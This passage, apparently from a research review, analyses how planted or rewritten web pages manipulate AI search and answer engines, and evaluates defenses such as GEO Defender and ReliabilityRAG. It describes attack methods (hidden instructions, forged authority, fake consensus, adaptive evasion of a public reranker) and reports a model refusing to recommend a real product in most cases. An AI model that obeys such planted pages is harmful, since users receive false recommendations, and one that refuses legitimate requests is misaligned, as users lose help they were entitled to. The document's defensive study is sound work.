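The brands in SearchGEO were invented, so the real pages contained nothing against them. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how models handle a false article that other pages contradict. They generated fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not know the answers from training, and put one false article at the top of the first search results. Several true articles contradicted it, and the models could search without limit.

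GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 barely searched more (6.6 tool calls per question, up from 6.5), and the models' stated confidence stayed high. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, but they were a small group working in a single world, and the researchers had told them it was fictional, which may have put them on their guard. All six models were from OpenAI and are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products.

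Shah and Ozgur always put the false article first, which is presumably the best position for an attacker. Dong and colleagues put theirs last, and the attack still worked in 90.5% of cases when GPT-4.1-mini received the results of one search. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could run its own searches and to 57.4% in a deep-research system. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches, where the attack worked in 4.6% of cases. These rates are probably higher than a random set of bad pages would produce, because the attacks had already worked on another model.

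Much of the benefit of the deep-research system came from searching more. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 74% of cases when it could choose how many searches to run, up to nine, and in 37% when the researchers forced it to run all nine. But the unreliable page appeared only in the first search, so later searches returned only real results. Extra searches would help less against a page that keeps turning up, as the popular forum threads did in the Cornell Tech study.

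*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested models in simulated searches with ten results. The models accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one result was fabricated and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were, so the first fabricated result had most of the effect.

### Rejecting a real product

A model that never recommended anything would score a perfect 0% in SearchGEO. The 44 questions can't distinguish such a model from one with good judgment, because none of them is about a real product that the model doesn't know.

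In a smaller experiment, the same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the two best models in the main test, to suggest add-ons called "skills" for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant. With ordinary search results, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its skills in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. The researchers then planted three pages recommending a skill that didn't exist. Claude refused all 10 requests, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill and gave the command to install it every time.

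GPT-5.4-mini went from almost never failing to always failing when the subject changed. Even hidden text, which had never worked on it in the main test, worked in all four skill cases where the researchers tried it. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had been relying on its training to recognize familiar brands, since that training would not cover a market this new.

Claude's rejections may be limited to certain products and tasks. It did not reject the product in three cases involving Hermes Agent, a similar assistant, or in eight involving other developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only had to read information, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, though it gave a useful answer in only one of the four. These samples are very small and don't show that Claude generally rejects new products.

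The results show why a robustness score needs a false-rejection score beside it. Suppose users ask about 100 real but unfamiliar products and 5 fake ones. One model recommends 90 of the real products and 1 of the fakes, and another recommends 20 of the real ones and no fakes. The attack success rates are 20% and 0%, so the second model looks much better, but it avoided one bad recommendation and missed 70 more good ones. That tradeoff might be worth it for injectable drugs, but it would make no sense for restaurants.

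Models can't guard against planted evidence by distrusting whatever they don't recognize, because they often can't tell new real terms from invented ones. Davidson and colleagues asked models how real various terms seemed and calculated how often a real term scored higher than an invented one. Long-established terms nearly always did, but terms that had appeared since February 2026 did so only 56% to 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

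SafeSearch scored answers for helpfulness as well as safety, but the helpfulness score measures how useful an answer seems, not whether it is correct. When models ran their own searches, the average helpfulness score was slightly higher with the unreliable page than without it (92.2 against 91.4 out of 100). A better test would pair each fake product with an equally obscure real one, backed by the same number and kind of pages, and report error rates for both the fake and the real products.

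### Warning prompts

The simplest defense, reminding the model that some websites might be unreliable, had little effect when Dong and colleagues tested it. Screening the pages with GPT-4.1-mini beforehand cut the attack success rate roughly in half, although the model caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. GPT-4.1-mini was also among the most easily misled models when it had to answer the question itself.

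SearchGEO tested a longer warning on three models. It instructed them to rank sources by quality, check web addresses, treat every page as potentially hostile and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These reductions are worthwhile for a paragraph of text, but the smallest was for Gemini, the most vulnerable of the three. On Gemini, the warning stopped the hidden findings completely and reduced the success rate of synthetic consensus from 73% to 55%, but did not reduce it for citation chains (66% before, 68% after). An attacker can appear to meet the requirement for independent sources by planting three pages that seem unrelated.

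The software around a model can make it more or less vulnerable to forged authority. When the researchers ran the same questions through OpenClaw's standard setup, forged authority worked less often on DeepSeek and MiniMax but more than twice as often on Gemini (59%, up from 27%). They don't know which part of the setup was responsible. A company would have to test the model and its software together, because a good score for the model alone may not hold once the software is added.

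Bi and colleagues found that warnings made agents check more but seldom led them to drop a false claim they had already adopted. Training can help more, at least in simple cases. Schuster and colleagues first told models to ignore repetition, which helped somewhat. They then trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a text appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition, though nobody has tried it on real web pages that say the same thing in different words.

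Asking a model to review its own answer is unlikely to catch much manipulation. A second model would make a better reviewer, even without seeing the sources. On the technology questions, the models in SearchGEO rated the credibility of their own successfully manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. GPT-5.4-mini, given only the question and the answer, rated the same answers at 0.30.

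## True pages rewritten to be cited, and a reranker trained against them

The planted pages in SearchGEO praised products that did not exist, so a careful checker could in principle have caught them. Fact-checking does not help when a seller adds no hidden instructions and only rewrites a true page in the style that answer engines prefer to cite.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, a defense against such rewriting. It cut the share of answers that cited a rewritten page from 50.32% to 6.20%. How good that result is depends partly on whether the rewritten pages deserved to be cited.

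### How researchers first measured GEO

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term generative engine optimization in *GEO*. For each of 1,000 test questions, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and asked for an answer with citations. They picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and compared the answers.

They measured a page's visibility by how many of the answer's words were in sentences citing it, and gave earlier sentences more weight:

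visibility = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The upper sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and the lower sum covers all n sentences. Each sentence s has |s| words, and pos(s) is its position in the answer. In a ten-sentence answer, a word in the first sentence has a weight of about 0.90 and a word in the last has 0.37. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the five pages' shares added up to 100%.

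| Change to the page | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| Sources cited | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7% |

Marketers often repeat the paper's claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". The figure comes mainly from an increase from 19.3% to 27.2%, which is 41% in relative terms but only 7.9 percentage points. It also applies only to pages the model has already received. Martinez describes a later test, SAGEO Arena, that restored the retrieval and reranking steps that select those pages. In that test, rewriting the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20, and final citations fell by 6%.

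Some of the original rewrites were not clearly true, either. One added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots at work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once by adding citations, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115.1% on average and the first-ranked page's fell by 30.3%. The shares always add up to 100%, so the fifth page gained at other pages' expense. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this as a chance for small businesses to compete with large ones, which may be right, but they did not test whether the fifth page deserved its gain. In C-SEO Bench, another benchmark that Martinez reviews, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement. The gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same methods, which suggests that competition reduces them.

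### When every seller manipulates

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that page text could change what deployed engines recommended. They put pages for invented cameras on their laboratory's website and asked Bing Copilot to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Manipulating a page raised its camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. They reported the problem to the engines' operators in March 2024.

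Most of these pages used hidden instructions, but sometimes greeting the engine and praising the product was enough. The questions named the cameras and the website, so the test didn't show whether the pages would be retrieved without those names. Microsoft has since added protections, and the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

The incentives have probably lasted longer. The researchers asked for a recommendation among four competing products and varied how many of the sellers manipulated their pages. A seller who manipulated its page did better than one who didn't, but when many did, all of them got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated.

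Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses invented numbers for two sellers, showing how many recommendations each gets from 100 questions.

| | B leaves its page alone | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its page alone** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| **A manipulates** | A 70, B 20 | A 35, B 35 |

A gets more by manipulating whether B manipulates (35 instead of 20) or not (70 instead of 50). The same is true for B, so both manipulate and get 35 each, although each would get 50 if neither did.

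Sellers meet again and again, however, and the fear of retaliation might restrain them. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analyzes this repeated version. Suppose that once either seller manipulates, both do so forever, and that each seller values the next round at δ times the current one. With the table's numbers, holding back pays if

50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 70 + 35δ / (1 − δ)

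which simplifies to δ ≥ 20/35, or about 0.57. Sellers who care enough about the future will leave their pages alone.

Hu also finds that reducing the success rate of attacks can sometimes encourage more attempts. Suppose a defense lowers the lone manipulator's result from 70 to 60, but raises each seller's result when both manipulate from 35 to 45. The threshold for δ then rises to 10/15, or about 0.67, because retaliation now does less harm. This isn't much of an argument against defenses, since the worst outcome for both sellers has improved.

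Hu's basic model has two sellers who can each see what the other has done. Real markets have many sellers, and a true page rewritten for citations can look like any other good page, so fear of retaliation probably won't deter many of them. But true rewrites may do less collective damage than the attacks on Bing and Perplexity, since they give a language model little reason to refuse to answer, and readers might benefit from clearer pages. Sellers may mostly be paying for rewrites that offset one another.

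### When optimization becomes manipulation

Suppose a herbicide seller has an accurate page about lawn weeds. The seller adds a real quotation from a turf scientist, a correct statistic and clearer headings. An answer engine now cites this page instead of a university's guide, which explains that many lawns need no herbicide.

There is a good case that the seller has done nothing wrong. The new page would pass Martinez's tests for honest optimization as long as the seller's commercial interest is clear. Nestaas and colleagues point out that ordinary search optimization treats matching a page to people's searches as good practice. Some useful pages also need this kind of help. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 949 uncited pages with cited ones retrieved for the same questions. In 23.6% of cases, the uncited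 page had a technical problem, such as important text that the engine could not load. Another 5.4% had the right information but presented it badly. The paper's repair tool raised citation rates by a relative 15% to 40% while changing only about 5% of the text.

The case against the seller is that the user wanted the best information on lawns, which the university had. Li and colleagues define an attack by its purpose, which is to influence the answer by making the engine more likely to select and cite a page. On this view, a rewrite can be manipulative even if every sentence is true, because it exploits how the model selects sources. Automated tools also make it easy to do this to thousands of pages.

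A publisher's purpose is a poor test, because the engine can't see why someone edited a page, and most publishers want both to inform people and to be cited. A more practical test would be whether the engine would still have chosen the page if the same information had been in plainer words. If not, the engine is overvaluing style, and it can correct that without deciding whether the herbicide seller is an attacker.

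### How GEO Defender works

GEO Defender has two parts. One changes which pages reach the answering model, and the other gives the model written advice on using them.

The researchers trained the first part on groups of three pages for each question: an original page, a version of it rewritten by a GEO method, and another relevant page that nobody had rewritten. They had only 36 groups, from 12 questions and three rewriting methods.

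They started with an existing reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, which judges whether a page meets the user's request. A page's score s is the strength of its preference for "yes" over "no". The researchers froze this model and trained a small set of additional weights that adjusts its scores. For both the frozen and the adjusted version, they turned the scores for a list of pages into shares that add up to 1:

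π(d) = e^(s(d)) / Σ e^(s(d′))

Here d is one page, and the sum runs over every page d′ in the list. With π₀ for the frozen reranker and π_θ for the adjusted one, the correction to a page, which the paper calls the defensive residual, is

r(d) = log(π_θ(d) / π₀(d))

If the frozen reranker gives a rewritten page a share of 0.30 and the adjusted one gives it 0.10, the page's residual is log(1/3), or about −1.10. If the original page's share rises from 0.20 to 0.30, its residual is about +0.41. A page whose share stays the same has a residual of zero.

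Training then minimizes a preference loss, which gets smaller as the preferred page's residual rises above the other's:

L_pref = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rewritten)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. Before training, both residuals are zero and the loss is about 0.69. With the residuals in the example, the loss falls to 0.62.

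The researchers apply this loss twice. In one version, the preferred page is the original, which teaches the reranker to undo the effect of the rewriting. In the other, the preferred page is the third page, so that the reranker doesn't simply memorize differences between particular pairs.

These two losses could be satisfied by promoting one ordinary page far above another. To discourage this, the researchers add a constraint:

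L_cons = (r(original) − r(other ordinary page))²

The constraint is zero when both ordinary pages receive the same correction, which keeps them in the order the frozen reranker gave them. The total loss is 1.10 times the first preference loss, plus 0.90 times the second, plus 0.15 times the constraint. For each question, the adjusted reranker scores ten pages and passes the five highest-scoring ones to the answering model.

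Some rewritten pages still get through, so the second part of the defense is a set of written rules that the answering model, which is never retrained, reads along with the pages. Another model, the analyzer, compares cases where the defense worked with cases where the answer used a rewritten page or overlooked good ordinary pages, then proposes adding, changing, merging or deleting rules. Each rule describes warning signs, signs that a page is probably fine, and when the rule applies. It also advises the model to use the page normally, keep it only as a backup or ignore it. Most of the benefit came from the first round of rule-writing, which used only six examples.

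### What the results measure

The test used 88 new questions. For each, the researchers rewrote one of ten pages with each of seven GEO methods, which made 616 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. The researchers measured the use of ordinary pages by counting citations to them and comparing the total with the total for answers based on ten unaltered pages.

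| Model | Attack success, no defense | With a warning prompt | With GEO Defender | Use of ordinary pages, no defense | With GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.45% | 36.36% | 5.03% | 89.66% | 86.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.92% | 48.38% | 5.52% | 88.75% | 105.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.35% | 49.03% | 5.19% | 86.16% | 87.19% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.76% | 50.32% | 7.47% | 86.46% | 87.64% |
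| GLM-5.2 | 51.14% | 50.81% | 7.79% | 87.96% | 103.84% |
| Average | 50.32% | 46.98% | 6.20% | 87.80% | 94.12% |

Attack success drops by a large and similar amount for all five models. By comparison, a filter for unpredictable wording had almost no effect (50.03%). It flagged 4.5% of the ordinary pages but only 2.4% of the rewritten ones it was meant to catch.

The 94.12% result is less uniform across models. Three models cited ordinary pages at about 87% of their rate with unaltered pages, while the other two cited more of them. The measure also only counts citations, so it doesn't show whether the models used the best sources. When GPT-5.5 compared the defended answers with answers from unaltered pages, it rated about a quarter of the defended ones worse and about a quarter better. The average difference was negligible, though GPT-5.5's own answers got slightly worse.

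On GPT-5.5, the reranker and the written rules each cut attack success to about 10% when used alone. The reranker kept the use of ordinary pages at 98.79%, while the rules reduced it to 77.99%. Using both cut attack success to 5.03% and left the use of ordinary pages at 86.68%. The reranker therefore provided most of the protection with little effect on ordinary pages, and an engine might reasonably leave out the rules.

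The 50.32% is harder to interpret because an engine would sometimes have cited the same page if it hadn't been rewritten. Li and colleagues don't report how often, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Without a defense, citations to ordinary pages fell by 12.2%, and 50.32% of answers cited the rewritten page. If the total number of citations stayed the same, an answer based on unaltered pages cited about 4.1 of its five pages (0.5032/0.122). It would then cite a page picked at random from the original ten about 41% of the time.

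The estimate suggests that much of the "attack success" was ordinary citation, though the selected pages may not have been typical and rewriting may have changed the total number of citations. The estimate is consistent with the study's finding that the frozen reranker put 56% of the rewritten pages in its top five, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

If 41% is about right, a defense that only canceled the effect of rewriting would have lowered the citation rate to about 41%. GEO Defender lowered it to 6%, so it apparently penalizes rewritten pages heavily instead of treating them like their originals. The preference loss makes this likely because it never reaches zero, so training keeps rewarding a wider gap even after the rewritten page has lost its advantage.

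### Unseen methods and attackers who adapt

Four of the seven rewriting methods in the test, including the original one by Aggarwal and colleagues, were not used in training. The defense worked about as well on the original method and one of the other three as on the methods used in training. Results for the remaining two varied more between models, but the defense still helped substantially. The written rules also transferred well between models, with attack success staying between 4.06% and 9.09% when one model used rules developed with another.

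This is good evidence that the defense does more than memorize three methods. However, all seven methods have language models rewrite pages to suit language models, so the rewritten pages may look alike in ways that a new attacker could avoid. Surprisingly, 36 examples were enough, possibly because the reranker learned to recognize text polished by a language model, whatever the purpose. The researchers could have checked this by including ordinary pages that a model had tidied up for human readers.

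They did not test attackers who know about the defense, which is a serious gap because its code and the underlying reranker are public. An attacker could run a copy, rewrite a page, check its score and try again until it passes. Tian and colleagues' repair tool already works similarly against an answer engine. It edits a page, checks whether the engine cites it and, if not, diagnoses the failure and edits it again. An engine could keep its own trained weights secret, but the attacker would still see which pages it cites.

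The defense might remain useful even if attackers adapt to it. If the only way past the reranker is to write like an ordinary page, the attacker loses the advantage of rewriting. But some wording may get past the reranker and still make the answering model more likely to cite the page. An experiment with attackers who adapt would show how easy that wording is to find.

### Honest pages written in the same style

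A hospital may also put statistics, quotations and clear headings on its pages because patients find them useful. GEO Defender's constraint does little to protect such a page. It keeps two unrewritten pages in their usual order, but the reranker is trained to lower the scores of pages that resemble the rewritten examples, as the hospital's might. Some of the ordinary pages in the test were probably well written too, and the models kept using most ordinary pages, which is somewhat reassuring. But the study has no separate error rate for honest pages in the style that the reranker learned to score lower.

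The training examples also rest on a debatable definition of an attack. AutoGEO is one of the three methods behind them, and GEO Defender treats every page it rewrites as an attack. But *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), which introduced AutoGEO, also measured whether rewritten pages kept the engine's answers useful.

*Counter-GEO-Bench*, by contrast, counts a rewritten page as an attack only if the rewrite adds a false claim. For each of 247 questions, a language model rewrote a page twice, once with its facts intact and once with a false claim added. Blocking the accurate version counts as an error. Three general-purpose safety tools reduced the false pages' success rate by at most 5.7% in relative terms. A small detector trained on such pairs reduced that rate from 55.7% to about 29%, with almost no change in answer quality.

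That detector is much less effective than GEO Defender appears to be, but it is designed not to penalize honest publishers. It is too small to store the facts needed to check most claims, so it presumably detects the fake citations and invented authority that accompanied the false ones. It would probably not flag the herbicide seller, whose additions were real.

An engine could train its reranker to give a true page and its rewritten version the same score by replacing the preference loss with a penalty on any difference between the two scores. This should remove most of the incentive to rewrite true pages for the reranker, and an honest site would lose only the advantage of its style. But the reranker might also stop rewarding clear writing that helps readers. None of these studies tested this approach.

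Mistakes would probably hurt small companies more than large ones. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion may penalize small publishers that are legitimately describing their own products. A large brand might survive a lower score because many other sites mention it, but a small company's own page may be the only detailed source on what it sells. If its owner used a chatbot to improve the wording, the page could disappear from AI answers without the owner learning why.

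## A defence with a proof: weighing sources by rank and agreement

GEO Defender learned to recognize rewritten pages from examples, so an attacker who writes differently may get past it. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks whether pages agree with one another instead of how they are written. It keeps the largest group of pages that don't contradict one another and uses search rank to settle ties. The paper also proves that hostile pages almost never get into that group under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet on the real web.

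### The largest group without contradictions

The engine retrieves a ranked list of pages, and the language model answers the question separately for each page, using only that page. This keeps a hidden instruction on one page from affecting the model's answers from the others. If a page doesn't contain an answer, the model outputs "I don't know" and the engine drops the page.

A smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradict each other. Each page becomes a point in a graph, and a line joins two points if that probability is above 0.5. The algorithm finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. It tries every set, which takes milliseconds because ten pages have only 1,024 possible sets and twenty have about a million. If several sets tie for largest, the algorithm compares their highest-ranked pages, so a set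 that includes page 1 always beats one of the same size that doesn't. The larger model then writes the final answer from the chosen pages.

Suppose someone asks whether a lawn herbicide is safe for dogs, and the engine finds five pages. Pages 1, 2 and 4 support the answer "no". Pages 3 and 5, both from the seller, support "yes". Six lines join the seller's pages to the others, so the two largest sets are {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5}. The table shows what happens if page 4 changes.

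| Page 4 | Pages supporting "no" | Pages supporting "yes" | Pages the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports "no" | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Also comes from the seller | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Has no answer | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 2 |

When the seller controls page 4, its three pages win even though the honest pages have the top two places. Rank only breaks ties, as it does in the last row.

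Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could give each page a weight based on its rank and choose the set with the greatest total weight. The effect would depend on how quickly the weights fall. If each page weighs 0.9 times as much as the one above it, the seller's three pages still win by about 2.20 to 1.90. If the factor is 0.8, the two honest pages win by 1.80 to 1.56. But steeper weights would help an attacker just as much if the planted pages ranked at the top.

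### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem covers k relevant pages, of which at most a fifth are hostile and the other m are honest. The contradiction test can make two kinds of mistake. It wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers with probability at most ε₁, and it misses one between an honest and a hostile answer with probability at most ε₂. The theorem requires

ε₁ < μ / m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

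for some small constants μ (below ½) and δ (below 1), where e is about 2.718. If k is large enough, the chance that the chosen set contains any hostile page then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The proof works because a hostile page can join a group of honest ones only if the test misses its contradiction with every page in the group. Even a test that misses 40% of contradictions would miss six in a row only 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). The hostile pages can't easily win as a separate group either, since they make up at most a fifth of the total. With a perfect test, the defense works as long as fewer than half the pages are hostile.

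The theorem makes no assumption about where the hostile pages rank. Shen and colleagues argue that attackers will find high positions harder to reach, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

It does need a very accurate test. With ten relevant pages, two of them hostile, and μ set to ¼, the test must wrongly separate fewer than about 3% of honest pairs and miss fewer than about 23% of real contradictions. The limit on wrongly separated pairs also gets stricter as the list grows. A test that wrongly separates 5% of honest pairs can't meet it with ten or more honest pages, although the theorem only promises anything for large k. The researchers' own test gets about 9% of ordinary benchmark items wrong and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. (Those figures include other kinds of mistake, so they aren't direct estimates of ε₁ or ε₂.)

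For short lists, the better evidence is a simulation of 5,000 random graphs per setting. The simulated test wrongly marked 5% of honest pairs as contradictory and missed either 20% or 40% of real contradictions. Hostile pages rarely got into the chosen set until more than about three of ten pages, or seven of twenty, were hostile.

Both the proof and the simulation assume that the test's mistakes on different pairs are independent, which applies the noise model to the test instead of the web. An attacker who finds wording that the test misreads could use it against every honest page at once, and six misses in a row might then be almost as likely as one.

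### Sampling from longer lists

Fifty pages can form about a thousand trillion sets, too many to check. For longer lists, the engine therefore draws two pages at random, has the model answer from that pair, and repeats this 20 times. The 20 answers replace the pages as the points in the graph.

Rank matters much more here, because the engine is more likely to draw highly ranked pages. In the experiments, each page had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked just above it. The top page therefore had about 10% of the total weight, more than the bottom 25 pages combined (about 7%).

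If hostile pages hold a share η of the weight, a pair contains none of them with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1, that is 81%, so about 16 of the 20 pairs should be clean. The chance that fewer than half are clean is at most

e^(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.02

The researchers conclude that the method gives a robust answer at least 97.86% of the time in this case. They assume that the graph step never fails when most pairs are clean, which requires a reliable contradiction test. The guarantee no longer applies once hostile pages hold more than about 29% of the weight, so it would not cover an attacker who controlled the top four pages, which together hold 35%.

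A single hostile page in first place has almost exactly the 10% share in this example. When the researchers tested this with the model Mistral-7B on news questions, the hostile page was among the pages finally selected for 61.4% of the questions. It didn't always do harm, since the model could still answer correctly from a pair with one honest page. But the gap from the theory is large. One likely reason is that most of the retrieved pages were useless, with only 26% containing the correct answer word for word. If those pages were spread evenly through the list, removing the "I don't know" answers would raise the share of pairs with the hostile page from 19% to about 34%.

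### A stricter guarantee that ignores rank

Three of the researchers had already worked on RobustRAG, which deliberately ignores rank. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, also have the model answer from separate pages or small groups of pages. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword and gives the model only the frequent keywords for its final answer. If seven answers name Everest as the highest mountain and one answer, based on a planted page, names Fuji, then Fuji is counted once, however often the planted page repeats it. Another version combines the groups' predictions one word at a time. Each prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, which limits how far one group can shift the result.

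These limits let the researchers calculate, for a particular question, whether a given number of planted pages could change a correct answer, whatever the pages contained. On the news questions, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack. The researchers could certify that it would stay right under attack for 38% of the questions, so almost half of its correct answers had no guarantee. They mostly allowed for one hostile page in ten. Their guarantee is of a stronger kind than ReliabilityRAG's, because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of a contradiction test and holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

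Xiang and colleagues exclude rank because attackers can manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues include it because search companies have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to capture. Both have a point, and which is closer to the truth probably depends on the topic. Old-fashioned spam rarely gets into AI answers on crowded topics, but Germain's hot dog article, on a topic with little competition, got into them within a day.

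In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object that RobustRAG needs many pages that each answer the question alone, and a separate model call for each one. The same objection applies to ReliabilityRAG. The paper's two filters work earlier, when the engine retrieves the pages. RAGPart splits each page into fragments and averages their numerical representations, so that a few planted words have less influence. RAGMask hides short stretches of text one at a time and removes any whose absence sharply lowers the page's similarity to the question. Both target text added to get a page retrieved. A planted comment on a popular forum thread doesn't need such text, because engines already retrieve the thread.

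### Accuracy under attack, and the cost

Shen and colleagues used 100 news questions, 500 questions from each of two standard collections, and 50 requests for biographies. They used snippets from Google results as the pages. GPT-4o wrote a false answer to each question and a text supporting it. The researchers replaced one snippet either with that text or with an instruction to give the false answer, usually repeated ten times. The table shows the results for instructions when GPT-4o mini answered from ten snippets.

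| Task and defense | No attack | Hostile page first | Hostile page last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defense | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, no defense | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

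The figures for biographies are quality scores out of 100 from GPT-4o. When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG reduced performance very little, whereas RobustRAG lost a lot of detail in biographies because it wrote them from keywords. Tests with false texts gave broadly similar results.

Another experiment helps show which part of the defense makes it effective. The researchers inverted each result of the contradiction test with 50% probability, which amounts to replacing the test with a coin toss. The table compares this with the normal sampling method, again using Mistral-7B on the news questions.

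| Hostile page's position among 50 | No defense | With a coin toss | With the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 42% | 54% |
| 25 | 20% | 66% | 68% |
| 50 | 9% | 65% | 72% |

When the hostile page ranked in the middle or at the bottom, nearly all of the improvement came without a working contradiction test, because weighting by rank meant the engine rarely drew that page. The test made a clear difference only when the hostile page ranked first, where the weighting favored the attacker. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

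ReliabilityRAG also resisted several hostile pages better than RobustRAG did. With four of the ten pages hostile, it answered about 52% of the news questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. But the attacked pages were always the lowest-ranked. The researchers had also replaced every page that lacked the right answer with a rewording of one that contained it, so the six honest pages all agreed, which would rarely happen in a real attack.

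They tried one attack designed for this defense. If the right answer is A, the planted page tells the model to answer "A or B", which the test rarely treats as a contradiction. When the planted page ranked first, this raised the share of questions for which it was selected from 61.4% to 72.4%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually answered A. They recognize that a page could defeat the proof if it led the model to the right answer when read alone and to a false one when read with other pages, but they didn't test this.

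The defence adds a modest delay. With Mistral-7B on one high-end graphics processor, ten snippets took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.17, and fifty took 1.32 seconds instead of 0.25. Most of the increase comes from the model answering separately from each page or pair. Full pages would take longer, and a deep-research agent would have to repeat the process for dozens of searches.

### Judging the source

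An engine can also give some sources more weight before comparing what they claim. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a way to weight sites for ordinary search. A person checks a small set of sites, and trust spreads from the good ones along their links. Their experiment on 31 million sites started from fewer than 200 good ones. Each page divides its trust equally among the pages it links to. If two pages each have a trust score of 1, and one has two links and the other three, a page they both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Trust also fades with each step away from the checked sites.

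A thousand planted pages that link to one another get no trust this way unless a trusted page links to one of them. This is an advantage over counting agreement, which an attacker can manufacture alone. But the method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues noted that spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, and that some set up "honey pots", pages with useful content to attract honest links. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison added that the checked sites may cover some topics poorly and that the method favors larger communities. An honest site on an obscure subject could therefore get little trust.

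Links measure a site's reputation, not its accuracy. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google scored sources by the correctness of their facts. Software extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web, and a statistical model estimated which errors came from the pages and which from the extraction. This produced trust scores for 119 million pages. An attacker could presumably earn a good score by copying hundreds of true facts and adding one false one.

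Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a much simpler version, a reranker with a reliability prior, meaning a level of trust that someone assigns to each type of source in advance:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

The reliability values range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with government pages at 0.90 and user posts at 0.40. A user post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36, while a government page with a similarity of only 0.50 scores 0.45. The researchers chose these values by judgment.

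The test used 120 health documents, ten of them hostile, and ten questions. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of hostile documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places, and it rose for two of the questions. This was an easy test for the defense, because every hostile document had an accurate label such as "AI-generated". The reranker would help an attacker who got a false article labeled as peer-reviewed. The invented medical journals in SearchGEO might well get that label if an engine judged the source type from the page itself.

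The study used only ten questions, so it is limited evidence of how well source weighting works in general. It suggests that a reranker can improve average result quality while barely reducing the number of hostile pages. A prior makes more sense where an engine can identify the source independently, as with an airline's official domain, than where it relies on a label the page supplies.

### Three conditions outside the proof

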